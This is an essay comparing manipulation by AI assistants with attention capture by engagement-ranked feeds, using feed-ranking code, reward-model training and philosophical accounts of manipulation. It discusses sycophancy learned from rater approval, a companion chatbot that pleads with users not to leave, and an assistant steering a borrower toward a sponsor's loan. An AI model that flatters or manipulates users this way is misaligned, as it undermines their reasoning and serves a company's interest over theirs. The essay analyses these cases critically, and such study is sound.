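# Manipulation by AI Assistants and Attention Capture by Online Platforms: Are They Different Wrongs?

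## Engagement-ranked feeds, AI assistants and the terms used to judge them

An engagement-ranked feed is a stream of posts or videos that software selects and orders for each user by predicting what that user will click on, watch or reply to. An AI assistant is a general conversational system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers questions, gives advice and may act for its user. Companion chatbots are similar systems that companies offer as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Critics say all of these products influence people in ways those people would not accept if they understood them. The usual complaint about feeds is attention capture, meaning that the software keeps people using it by whatever means work, whether or not they would endorse the time spent. Complaints about assistants and companions are more often about manipulation through flattery, emotional pressure or advice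 skewed toward someone else's interest.

People disagree about whether manipulation by AI assistants and attention capture by online platforms are the same wrong. Some think feeds and assistants do the same thing to people by different technical means. Others think an assistant's manipulation is worse because users trust it as an adviser. A third group considers attention capture a separate and larger wrong. Sceptics reply that neither is wrong unless it deceives someone or does real damage. The answer matters in practice because a law against manipulation may not cover a product that shows people only true things they find hard to stop looking at.

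### How a feed ranks posts

The social network X released the code for its main feed, For You, in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*) and updated it in May. An outsider can follow a single request through the system using the accompanying documentation (X, 2026).

When a user opens the feed, the software fetches her recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts, some of them recent posts from those accounts and the rest from accounts she doesn't follow. To find the second group, one model turns her history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system selects the posts whose numbers best match hers. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and anything from accounts she has blocked.

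Next comes prediction. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, estimates the probability that she will take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. Most are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, clicking or dwelling (pausing on the post). Four are signs of annoyance: marking the post "not interested", muting or blocking its author, and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

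Score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The software lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, then shows the posts with the highest scores.

X's documentation gives the ranking formula but not the weights, which determine what kind of post ranks highest. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing examined older code, published in 2023 when the company was called Twitter, and found that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. Suppose the model gives one post a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Under those weights, ignoring other actions, its score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.32. A second post with a 30% chance of a like but only a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.177. The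 first post ranks higher, although the user is three times as likely to like the second. The formula also gives angry and grateful replies the same weight.

A user's new clicks and pauses enter the history that the model processes when she next refreshes her feed, so the feed can shift within minutes while the model itself stays the same. More slowly, a platform can retrain the model on the accumulated behaviour of all its users, so that the model's predictions reflect patterns no employee ever noticed. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system and relies on the transformer to determine relevance. Wiedemann's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that earlier versions of the code openly contained preferences for Elon Musk's posts, whereas a trained model now controls the selection. Nobody can tell from the published code which posts that model has come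 to favour for a given person.

### How developers train an assistant

A feed selects from things other people have made, while an assistant generates its own output. Developers shape that output in stages. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's initial training from "post-training", the techniques developers apply afterwards, and finds that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training.

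The model behind an AI assistant is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the one that actually came next more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a model that can continue almost any kind of writing, including a con artist's letter as readily as a doctor's.

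Post-training narrows that range. In a common method, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a number, r, chosen so that the gap between two numbers predicts the raters' choice:

Probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal rewards, a rater is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one. If their rewards differ by 2, the predicted chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring response is about 88%. The raters may be paid workers, users pressing a thumbs-up button, or another AI model applying written guidelines. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer can supply the reward instead. Training then adjusts the assistant's parameters over many rounds to earn more reward.

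A rater may prefer an answer that agrees with her over a better one. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that training on human feedback can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Training on user approval can therefore produce manipulation that no developer asked for.

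Finally, product testing can influence an assistant. A company can give two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and count how many in each group still come back a week or a month later. If it keeps the version that a larger share of users return to, return visits have helped to shape the assistant, much as dwell time shapes a feed. This influence is coarser than feed ranking, because a ranking system applies its measure of engagement to every post it places, while a retention test picks between whole versions of a product. A developer can narrow that difference by including predicted engagement in the reward signal used to train the assistant. The training technique allows this but does not require it.

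### How the companies earn money

Advertising funds most feeds. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took in $63.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The more time people spend in a feed, the more advertisements the platform can show them.

Assistants have a wider mix of income. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for businesses and fees from developers who build on the company's models. Advertising is new there and growing fast. It reached an annualised rate of $1 billion within 200 days of launch, and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the finance chief put the rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion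 before the holidays. An annualised rate scales up recent revenue to a full year, so a figure from the busiest shopping days probably makes the business look bigger than it is. OpenAI's advertising revenue is still small beside Meta's. Its advertisers are also buying something different from a place in a feed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* offers them access to people "as they explore, compare and decide what to buy".

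Commissions are the third source. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse, its personal agent, helps to complete a sale.

These arrangements reward different behaviour. Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of conversation adds to the company's computing costs but brings in no extra fee, so the company has reason to value renewals over long sessions, although a user who has grown attached to a chatbot may well renew. A company paid by commission earns money when the user buys, however little time she spends. Some companies that run assistants therefore have an incentive to influence a single decision, and not all of them share a feed operator's incentive to prolong use.

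Such decisions now include purchases that the assistant carries out. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that notices a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once she approves. Users in the United States can also approve a Dot's purchases through a payment feature in ChatGPT, and the agents will soon have their own email addresses, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

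Meta's Muse already sends email, books travel and shops. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up in its first six weeks, a quarter of them use it daily, and the average purchase exceeds $200. Osmonbekov observes that shoppers who delegate the search to Muse give Meta more influence over which sellers they find. A feed can show a shopper a seller's advertisement, while an agent can determine which sellers she hears about and then pay one of them.

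### Three test cases

The disagreement between the four views is easiest to see in particular cases, and three simplified ones will do most of the work.

In the **feed case**, a ranking system has learned that one user scrolls longest after posts that make her feel left out, such as posts about friends at a party or former colleagues on a trip nobody mentioned to her. The posts are genuine, and no employee chose them or knows anything about her. The software contains a statistical association between such posts and long sessions, but no rule about loneliness.

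In the **companion case**, a user says goodbye to a companion chatbot, and it answers with a plea to stay. He is free to close the app, and nothing happens to him if he does.

In the **adviser case**, a user asks an assistant for the best loan for her circumstances, and it steers her to a sponsor's product because the sponsor pays. The case does not specify whether the reply contains anything false, whether a label discloses the payment, or whether another lender would have served her better, and some of the views depend on those details.

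### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

Persuasion is any attempt to change beliefs or choices through communication. It is rational when it offers reasons the person can assess, as when an assistant sets out the interest rates and fees of two loans side by side. El-Sayed and colleagues exclude from rational persuasion any argument made in a language or technical jargon that the listener cannot follow, and regard it as disguised manipulation.

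Coercion works by threats or by incentives that a person cannot reasonably resist. An agent would be coercing a user if it threatened to forward her private messages to her employer unless she renewed her subscription. Deception causes a false belief, on most accounts intentionally, as when a chatbot poses as a licensed therapist.

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually consider wrong, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. A standard example is a fitness coach who shames a client about her body to get her to exercise. The coach need not deceive her, since shame can motivate a person without giving them a false belief. For AI systems, El-Sayed and colleagues propose a working definition with three conditions. The output must be likely to shape, reinforce or change what users do, believe or prefer; it must do so by exploiting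 cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it must be likely to degrade the user's decision-making. One cognitive bias is that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so a warning that a discount is about to end may influence them more than simply offering the discount.

That third condition is about autonomy, a person's ability to make choices based on her own reasons and commitments. Autonomy does not require choosing well. Someone who compares two loans and takes the more expensive one because she likes the local bank has still chosen autonomously.

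El-Sayed and colleagues then distinguish process harm, which lies in how a person is influenced, from outcome harm, which follows from what she goes on to believe or do. On their account, rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and the new diet might turn into an eating disorder. Manipulation involves process harm whatever happens afterwards. If the sponsor's loan in the adviser case happens to be the cheapest on the market, the user has lost no money, but the assistant has still interfered with how she decided. Many philosophers therefore call manipulation a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it.

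The authors have practical reasons for concentrating on process. Outcomes vary from person to person (advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight), and they find wide agreement that the process of manipulation itself harms people. But anyone who thinks influence is wrong only when it deceives or does real damage will question whether the lucky borrower was wronged. The authors also concede that most real conversations mix rational and manipulative elements. The coach who shames his client may also be giving her good medical reasons to exercise.

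El-Sayed and colleagues wrote their definitions for text that AI systems generate, and they include recommender systems only where these work together with generative models, so the definitions are also difficult to apply to feeds. The companion case fits fairly easily because the plea is a message that plays on guilt, and it may also deceive the user if he comes to believe that his leaving hurts someone. In the feed case, the ranking system sends the user no message of its own. It exploits a weakness and changes her behaviour, if only by keeping her scrolling, but it does this entirely through the order in which she sees other people's true and sincere posts. Whether that is manipulation depends on whether arranging what someone sees can count as manipulating her, and on whether manipulation requires intent.

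## The standard accounts of manipulation and the problem of intent

Philosophers developed the main accounts of manipulation by thinking about what people do to one another, such as when parents make their children feel guilty or doctors pressure their patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most of these accounts into those that treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. Another proposal treats manipulativeness as a vice. The most prominent account in writing about technology is a version of the bypassing account that defines manipulation as influence the target does not notice.

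### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily find out by trying to work out what was affecting her. Persuasion and coercion both happen in the open. A mugger's threat, for example, works only if the victim understands it.

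One of their examples is a doctor's online advertisement. Showing his contact details to visitors to a health website is probably harmless. But suppose he is a psychiatrist, and the advertisement goes only to people whose data suggest depression, at the hours when they are likely to feel worst. The wording could be identical, but the second campaign is manipulative because it exploits a weakness by selecting whom to reach and when, in a way the reader cannot see.

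The standard counterexamples are cases of open manipulation. When an estate agent fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies before a viewing, a buyer may know exactly what the agent is doing and still warm to the house, as Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. He also cites the "roach motel", a design that makes a subscription tedious to cancel. Customers can see what the company is doing, but the design often still stops them from cancelling. Barnhill, in *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes a father who tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to Brazil. She may recognise the guilt trip and cancel her holiday anyway.

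Susser and colleagues reply that people who guilt-trip others openly are usually trying to hide the strategy and failing. Once the daughter notices it, she can weigh it like any other influence, so her father has only attempted to manipulate her. They also accept that some obstructive designs inconvenience users without manipulating them. Their position is consistent, but it fits the cookie case badly. If the buyer knows what the smell is for and still raises her offer because of it, the agent has got what he wanted, and it is odd to call that a failed attempt. Klenk also objects on practical grounds that if manipulation must be hidden, exposing it is enough to end it, which puts the burden on users to stay alert when it should fall on the company.

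The account also ties manipulation closely to autonomy. Susser and colleagues argue that covert influence leads people to act toward ends they haven't chosen, or for reasons that aren't their own. A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, holds that a person can remain fully autonomous while being manipulated, so researchers would have to test whether online services reduce autonomy.

### Bypassing reason

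On the bypassing account, a manipulator influences the target without engaging their capacity to deliberate. The clearest example would be a subliminal message that made cinema audiences buy a drink, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. But guilt trips, flattery and nagging all give the target something to think about, so a strict version of the account would exclude most of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

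A looser version, on which any non-rational influence is manipulation, includes too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of dressing up for a job interview and showing graphic pictures of what smoking does. Klenk's counterexample is testimony. A traveller who asks a local where the station is will usually accept his answer because he seems credible, without consciously deliberating about it, but he has not manipulated her.

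Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, tests the account from the other side, with manipulators who work through their targets' reasoning. His Candidate Green runs for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which she knows voters will not support as a central policy. She learns from polling experts which other policies are popular, adopts them whether or not she believes in them, argues for them well and wins. Then she aggressively pursues the emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones. The voters therefore followed good arguments to a choice supported by good reasons, yet she still seems to have manipulated them.

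In another of his examples, a man plans to tell an acquaintance an outrageous lie in two months. To prepare, he gives her sensible advice, makes true claims she can check and criticises other people for lying. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. All the advice was good, yet if she later read his journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her throughout.

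These examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that manipulation always bypasses or damages reasoning. They are less of a problem for the hidden-influence account, because Green and the would-be liar both conceal their real aims.

### Trickery

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. Beliefs should be true, desires should follow what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Attention also has a norm, and a person falls short of it when she dwells on something that matters little to the choice in front of her. The manipulator's own view of what meets these norms is the one that counts, so a man who frightens a friend about a danger he sincerely believes in isn't manipulating her, even if he is wrong about the danger.

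Barnhill shows the appeal of this account with two cases. A bakery puts warm cookies in an open window to draw people in, and a homeowner bakes cookies before a viewing. The smell is a good reason to buy a cookie but a poor reason to buy a house, so only the homeowner is manipulating anyone, whether or not the buyers notice.

She still finds the definition too broad. A political adviser who tells a president that starting a war will help him win re-election encourages him to be more selfish than he should be, but this seems to her like advice rather than manipulation. She therefore adds that the target must fall short in a way that is typically against the target's interests, or likely to be so in the circumstances.

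Other cases suggest that the definition is too narrow. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a husband who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. He is manipulating her, but he needn't want her to believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate. Klenk also discusses a school cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat better and doesn't care whether they choose for good reasons. If they choose salad because of where it was, that is a side effect of the plan. A company that wants longer sessions could likewise benefit from its users' loneliness without aiming at it.

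### Pressure and vice

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about medical consent in 1986, described a patient who takes a drug because his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he refuses. He isn't convinced that he needs it. He could say no, but that would be awkward and might damage the relationship. Unlike coercion, this kind of pressure makes refusal less attractive but not unreasonable. The husband's threat, nagging and the tedious cancellation process all seem to fit this description.

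The pressure account does not cover every case of manipulation. In Gorin's example, a different doctor wants a ninety-year-old patient to decline an expensive treatment. He tells her truthfully that 10% of patients do not survive it, knowing that she would insist on having it if he told her that 90% do. She feels no pressure. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate people, so they would accept that their account leaves open whether the doctor manipulates her.

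Noggle has since tried to explain both trickery and pressure with a single account. In a 2025 book he argues that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, including acting against one's own better judgement, as people do when they give in to nagging. The patient with the disapproving doctor may not have made a mistake, though, since he may have sensibly decided that a good relationship with her was worth taking the drug. Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, gives up on strict definitions. He regards manipulation as a matter of degree, depending on how closely an influence resembles the clearest examples.

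Marcia Baron looked instead at the manipulator's character. In Aristotle's ethics, a virtue lies between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency. Baron's 2003 paper describes manipulativeness as an excess in how, when, to what extent and for what ends a person tries to influence others. Someone who won't try to stop a drunk friend from driving home has the corresponding deficiency. This explains why people call both trickery and pressure manipulation, since both overstep the proper limits on influencing others. But a mugger also oversteps those limits, as does someone who keeps offering excellent arguments after being told they are unwelcome, and neither is manipulating anyone.

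### Applying the accounts to the test cases

The adviser case is the easiest, because a company has deliberately sold its recommendation. On the hidden-influence account, the assistant manipulates the borrower if it conceals the payment, and a label that she reads and understands would remove the objection. The trickery account depends on what the company believes. If it thinks another loan would suit her better, it is trying to give her a false belief. If it knows that the sponsor's loan is the best one available, the only false belief it could be exploiting is that the recommendation is impartial, and a label would correct that too. Baron's account allows a harsher judgement, since selling influence over people who have come for help may be a vice even when the seller admits it. Her account would also count against a company that forbade its assistant to warn borrowers about ruinous loans.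 The assistant applies no pressure unless it adds something like a warning that the offer ends tonight.

The bypassing account does not distinguish the paid recommendation from an honest one, because the borrower accepts the paid recommendation on trust, just as she would accept honest testimony.

In the companion case, the plea is most clearly manipulative on the pressure account, because it makes leaving uncomfortable for the user while he remains free to go. It is also manipulative on the looser form of the bypassing account if guilt keeps him there. The trickery account applies too if someone was trying to make him feel guilty, since guilt about closing an app seems inappropriate, at least if the chatbot cannot be hurt. On the hidden-influence account, the answer depends on whether he understands the strategy behind the plea. He misses it if he takes the plea for a sign of affection,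 but if he recognises the plea as a way to keep him online and stays anyway, he has not been successfully manipulated.

The feed case has many of the features of manipulation. The user knows that software ranks the posts in her feed, but she could not easily discover that it favours the ones that make her feel left out. The ranking exploits a weakness, as the hidden-influence account requires. The party photographs may also take up more of her attention than she thinks they deserve, and she would then fall short of Noggle's norm for attention. But Susser and colleagues require the influence to be intentional, and Noggle requires an attempt. Baron's account requires a person, or something like one, whose character could be at fault.

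The pressure account does not cover this case, since nobody penalizes the user for putting her phone down. The bypassing account, at least in its simplest form, does not require intent, so it could cover her scrolling, much of which may be automatic. But a lot of harmless reading is automatic too, and the account provides no good way to distinguish the two.

### Who could have the intention

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, distinguish two requirements about intent. The general requirement is that a manipulator must be able to form intentions and act on them. The specific requirement is that a manipulator must intend something in particular, such as making another person violate a norm. For the general requirement, they report Baron's argument that it would be strange to apologise for manipulating someone by saying that you didn't mean to and didn't realise you were doing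 it.

An example from Kate Manne suggests, however, that manipulators need not be aware of their motives. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. But Joan still has motives, and it isn't obvious that the company, its employees or the algorithm has the relevant ones in the feed case.

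The company that runs a feed wants people to use it for longer, and it can pursue that goal through its plans and budgets. If organisations can have intentions, this is a good example of one. But the publisher of a thriller also wants to keep people reading, so this intention isn't enough for trickery. The company would also have to intend the user to feel left out when that feeling is inappropriate, or to give the posts more attention than they deserve, and in the feed case nobody at the company knows that this is happening.

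The company's position would change if it found out why its users were staying longer. Susser and colleagues recount a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which allegedly described an ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said that it had never used this information to target advertisements. If a company learned that such feelings were lengthening its users' sessions and left the ranking alone, it might fit Baron's 2014 description of a manipulator who aims to get someone to do something and is reckless about the means. That description is much harder to apply to a company that has never looked. Its ignorance may be careless, but that depends on what it should have checked, which the standard accounts do not settle.

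The work behind a feed can be divided among many employees. One engineer makes the model better at predicting replies, a manager decides how much a reply should count, and an analyst compares two versions of the app. Each of them can truthfully describe the purpose of their work without mentioning loneliness.

Automation can remove even the person who approves the result. Klenk, drawing on the work of design researcher Harry Brignull, describes tools that test different versions of a web page on visitors and then automatically install the most effective one. The winning version may contain a well-known manipulative design that the site's owner never asked for. The owner meant to increase sales, so the effect on visitors is no accident, but he did not intend to trick them.

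In the other two test cases, it is easier to identify someone who might be responsible. In the adviser case, someone agreed to take the sponsor's money. In the companion case, a writer may have scripted the plea to make users feel guilty. But the plea may instead have emerged from training that rewarded longer conversations, and then a responsible employee is as hard to find as in the feed case.

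The ranking algorithm is the only candidate that actually selected the posts. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) allows that YouTube's recommender system "wants" people to stay on the site, as a metaphor supported by what the system optimises for. This gives the system's influence a direction, but Noggle's account requires a manipulator to have a view about what the target ought to believe or feel, and the ranking system has no view about how lonely anyone should be. The system probably can't be reckless either, if recklessness means failing to care about something one is capable of caring about. Jongepier and Klenk leave open whether a manipulator needs that capacity.

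Intent is harder to assess in chatbots than in ranking formulas. Klenk notes that people generally think AI systems lack intentions, although generative AI has revived the debate, and that any intentions these systems did have might be opaque. Unlike a ranking formula, a chatbot can explain why a plea would make someone stay, but that explanation does not establish that the chatbot produced the plea for that reason.

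Suppose two companion chatbots send the same plea to the same user with the same effect, but only one plea was written by an employee to make him feel guilty. If manipulation requires a specific intention, only that plea is manipulative. Many people will find that hard to accept. One way to avoid this conclusion is to drop the intention requirement. Klenk instead asks whether the influence was chosen to reveal reasons to the user, and he thinks we can answer this for software by looking at its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions tracing the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. Some restriction does seem necessary, because a very tall man may intimidate the people he passes in the street without manipulating them.

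## First view: feeds and assistants commit the same wrong

Two accounts of manipulation avoid the problem of intent by focusing on why an influence takes the form it does. There is a reason a feed ranks posts as it does, and a reason a chatbot pleads with a user, even if nobody planned to manipulate anyone. If either account is right, feeds and assistants can wrong people in the same way, although a feed selects posts and an assistant writes sentences.

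### Indifference to reasons

In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) defends the indifference view of manipulation, which has two conditions. The influence must serve a goal, so accidental effects on people don't count. The choice of method must also be explained by something other than an aim to show the person reasons to go along with it. His example is a politician who puts a picture of foreign-looking people in an advertisement because it will stir up racial hatred. The picture gives voters no reason to support her, and she didn't choose it to give them one.

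Klenk (2021), in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, says roughly that a manipulator wants someone to do something and chooses a method for that purpose, but would have used it even if it didn't show the person any reason to do it. The manipulator needn't be conscious of thinking this way, and the target may know exactly what is going on. In one of Klenk's cases, an expert in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She understands the targeting and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

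This account handles some cases that are difficult for rival accounts. A local who directs a traveller to the station isn't manipulating her, because he wants her to know which way to walk. Gorin's Candidate Green is manipulating her voters, because she offers them good arguments only because she wants to win.

As Klenk applies the view in 2023, all that matters is why the influencer chose the method. Someone who tries to explain a decision and fails is not manipulating. Someone pursuing another end is manipulating even if they happen to reveal good reasons, which Klenk compares to a deceiver accidentally causing a true belief. A kind purpose makes no difference either. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, Klenk counts a mother as manipulating her son when she promises him chocolate the next day if he goes to bed now.

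To extend the account to software, Klenk interprets aims as functions. The function of a tedious cancellation process is to keep subscribers from leaving, which explains the design even if nobody at the company set out to trap anyone. YouTube's "watch next" suggestions have the function of keeping people watching. Klenk (2024) points out in *Rethinking Manipulation* that nothing in such a system checks whether an extremist video gives the viewer a reason to watch it. He also discusses Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, who said that Facebook's builders had asked how to "consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible". Even with such an admission, Klenk thinks, the link between what Parker intended and what the software later did to any one user is tenuous, whereas the software's function is easier to establish.

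Klenk also suggests a test, which compares what the system produced with what it would have produced if its purpose had been to reveal reasons to this user in this situation. A difference between the two is a sign of indifference. Suppose someone opens a fitness app to cancel her subscription. An app meant to reveal reasons might show her how often she had used it and what another year would cost. An app that shows her a weeping cartoon animal instead does badly on the test.

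The 2021 paper asks a slightly different question, which is whether the designers of the meditation app Headspace would have chosen its reminders even if the reminders gave users no reason to be mindful. If the designers would have chosen them anyway because they bring people back to the app, the reminders are manipulative. This question fits the definition better than the comparison with a conscientious adviser does, because an app that exists only to bring people back might, by luck, send the same reminder as the adviser. A mismatch is therefore evidence of manipulation, but the comparison can't rule manipulation out.

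### Influence that occurs because it works

Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson begin with the effect on the person. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) presents their account through an imaginary Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that people will find interesting. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows Americans of all political persuasions far-right videos calling for insurrection and advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, while others are repelled but can't look away. The engineer expected none of this, yet it is tempting to say that something has manipulated at least the second group.

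Defining manipulation as any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making would be a simple way to allow for this, but the definition is far too broad. If a streak of mud on a path looks like a snake, a walker may jump back before she has had time to think, and nobody would call this manipulation. The same is true of some influences from people. In the paper's example, Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he is overwhelmed by a desire to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed his reasoning as effectively as a manipulator could, but has not manipulated him.

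The paper therefore adds a condition. The behaviour must tend to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and it must occur partly because of that tendency. The stranger's face and the mud don't meet this condition, because the face would look the same whatever Daniel felt about it and the mud is there because of the rain. The imagined Instagram algorithm does meet it, since it shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to.

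The condition excludes the mud and the stranger, but it may still include too much. A newborn's cry gets exhausted parents out of bed before they have thought about it, and babies probably cry partly because crying has had that effect on parents throughout human history. A defender could accept that this is harmless manipulation, or restrict the account to behaviour that a person or company can change. The second option would suit the account's practical aim of getting companies to take precautions before they release such algorithms.

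### The argument for continuity

Using Klenk's account, someone who thinks feeds and assistants commit the same wrong can argue as follows:

1. A system manipulates a person if it functions to influence her and selects its means for their effect, whether or not they show her reasons to do what it gets her to do.
2. An engagement-ranked feed selects posts for their predicted effect on use, whether or not they show the user reasons to keep scrolling.
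3. An assistant that a company has trained or instructed to increase return visits, conversation length or sales selects its words in the same way.
4. It makes no difference to why a system selects its means whether it chooses among other people's posts or writes its own sentences.
5. So these feeds and these assistants both manipulate their users.
6. Manipulation is wrong because of this indifference to people's reasons.
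7. So these feeds and these assistants commit the same kind of wrong.

X's published ranking formula supports the second premise, since none of its terms measures whether a post gives the user a reason to do anything. Klenk claims more generally that aiming to maximise engagement crowds out the aim of revealing reasons. He considers the nutrition app Cronometer, which emails customers to tell them that most people who log an activity in their first week keep using the app. This gives them a reason of sorts. But if giving reasons merely happens to be the most reliable way to get customers to act, he thinks the aim is still to get them to act.

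The third premise doesn't apply to an assistant whose developer rewards it solely for accurate and relevant answers, so the argument cannot show that assistants in general manipulate people. Klenk suggested in early 2024 that developers might one day tune chatbots for effective influence. Training on raters' approval, which can reward flattery, is already a step in that direction.

The sixth premise is the least secure. Klenk defines manipulation but leaves open how wrong any particular case is. He thinks manipulation is generally somewhat worse than persuasion, because it fails to respect people's rationality and gives them less opportunity to assess their own reasons. But he also accepts that harm to vulnerable people makes a case worse. The argument can therefore show, at most, that feeds and assistants commit the same kind of wrong, not that they are equally bad.

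The feed case fits the argument closely. The ranking shows the user photographs of a party because such photographs lengthen her sessions, and it doesn't matter that they are genuine. She might learn something useful from them, such as that she should call her friends more often, but the system would have shown them to her even if she learned nothing.

On Pepp and her colleagues' account, only some of what the feed does is manipulative, while on Klenk's the whole ranking is. The same formula might also keep the user reading a long article because she finds it interesting, and this needn't bypass her reasoning. The party photographs do bypass it if they hold her attention through a feeling that she doesn't stop to examine. The feeling then lengthens the session, which helps explain why the photographs rank highly.

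Dropping the intention requirement helps most in the companion case. On both accounts, a plea that works through guilt is equally manipulative whether an employee scripted it or it emerged from training for longer conversations.

But a third possibility is that the chatbot pleads because people in the text it learned from often plead when a friend is leaving. In that case, the plea doesn't occur because of its effect on the user, and it is doubtful that either account applies. If the company then finds that users come back more often to a version that pleads, and keeps that version for this reason, the same plea would now be kept because of its effect on users.

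The two accounts differ on the adviser case. The assistant names that loan because the sponsor paid, so on Klenk's account the recommendation is manipulative even if the loan happens to be the cheapest. Labeling the recommendation as sponsored gives the borrower a reason to be cautious but doesn't fully solve the problem, since the assistant still picked the loan because of the payment. The company could avoid the charge of manipulation by accepting money only for loans its assistant would have recommended anyway, for reasons it was willing to show the borrower.

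On the influence-centred account, the case depends on whether the assistant bypasses the borrower's reasoning. Taking advice from a source that has been reliable is usually sensible, and she may compare several lenders before she signs. The account applies more clearly if the assistant steers her in this way because borrowers who trust it tend not to look further.

### The history of social media

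Campaigners have a more practical reason to treat feeds and assistants together. In *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster*, Barcay (2025), who directs the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, argues that technology companies follow a predictable course. They first attract users with helpful features, then turn to advertising and selling data when growth slows. Social media platforms followed this course from connecting people to harvesting their attention, and Barcay thinks AI companies have now reached the stage of making money from their users.

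Barcay imagines a 22-year-old who asks a chatbot how to impress people at her first job interview. The chatbot tells her to think first about her clothes. This may be good advice, or it may reflect the fact that fashion retailers bring in more advertising revenue than career counsellors, and she has no way of knowing which. This is a subtler version of the adviser case, because the advice could be biased even if no retailer paid for this particular answer. Barcay argues that if a company rewards a model for advertising revenue, the model will develop ways of influencing people that no engineer designed.

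OpenAI's recent history fits the first part of this prediction. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), internal documents later projected that the company would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026, and in January it announced it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Few people seem willing to pay to avoid them. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), only 8% of consumers said they would pay a monthly fee for AI without advertising, while 40% chose a free service with it.

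There is less evidence for the second part. OpenAI promised to label its advertisements, separate them from ChatGPT's answers and keep them away from sensitive topics. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* concedes that the first advertisements were familiar and banal, and appeared in a box marked "sponsored". As long as OpenAI keeps its promise, advertisers don't determine what ChatGPT recommends in its answers.

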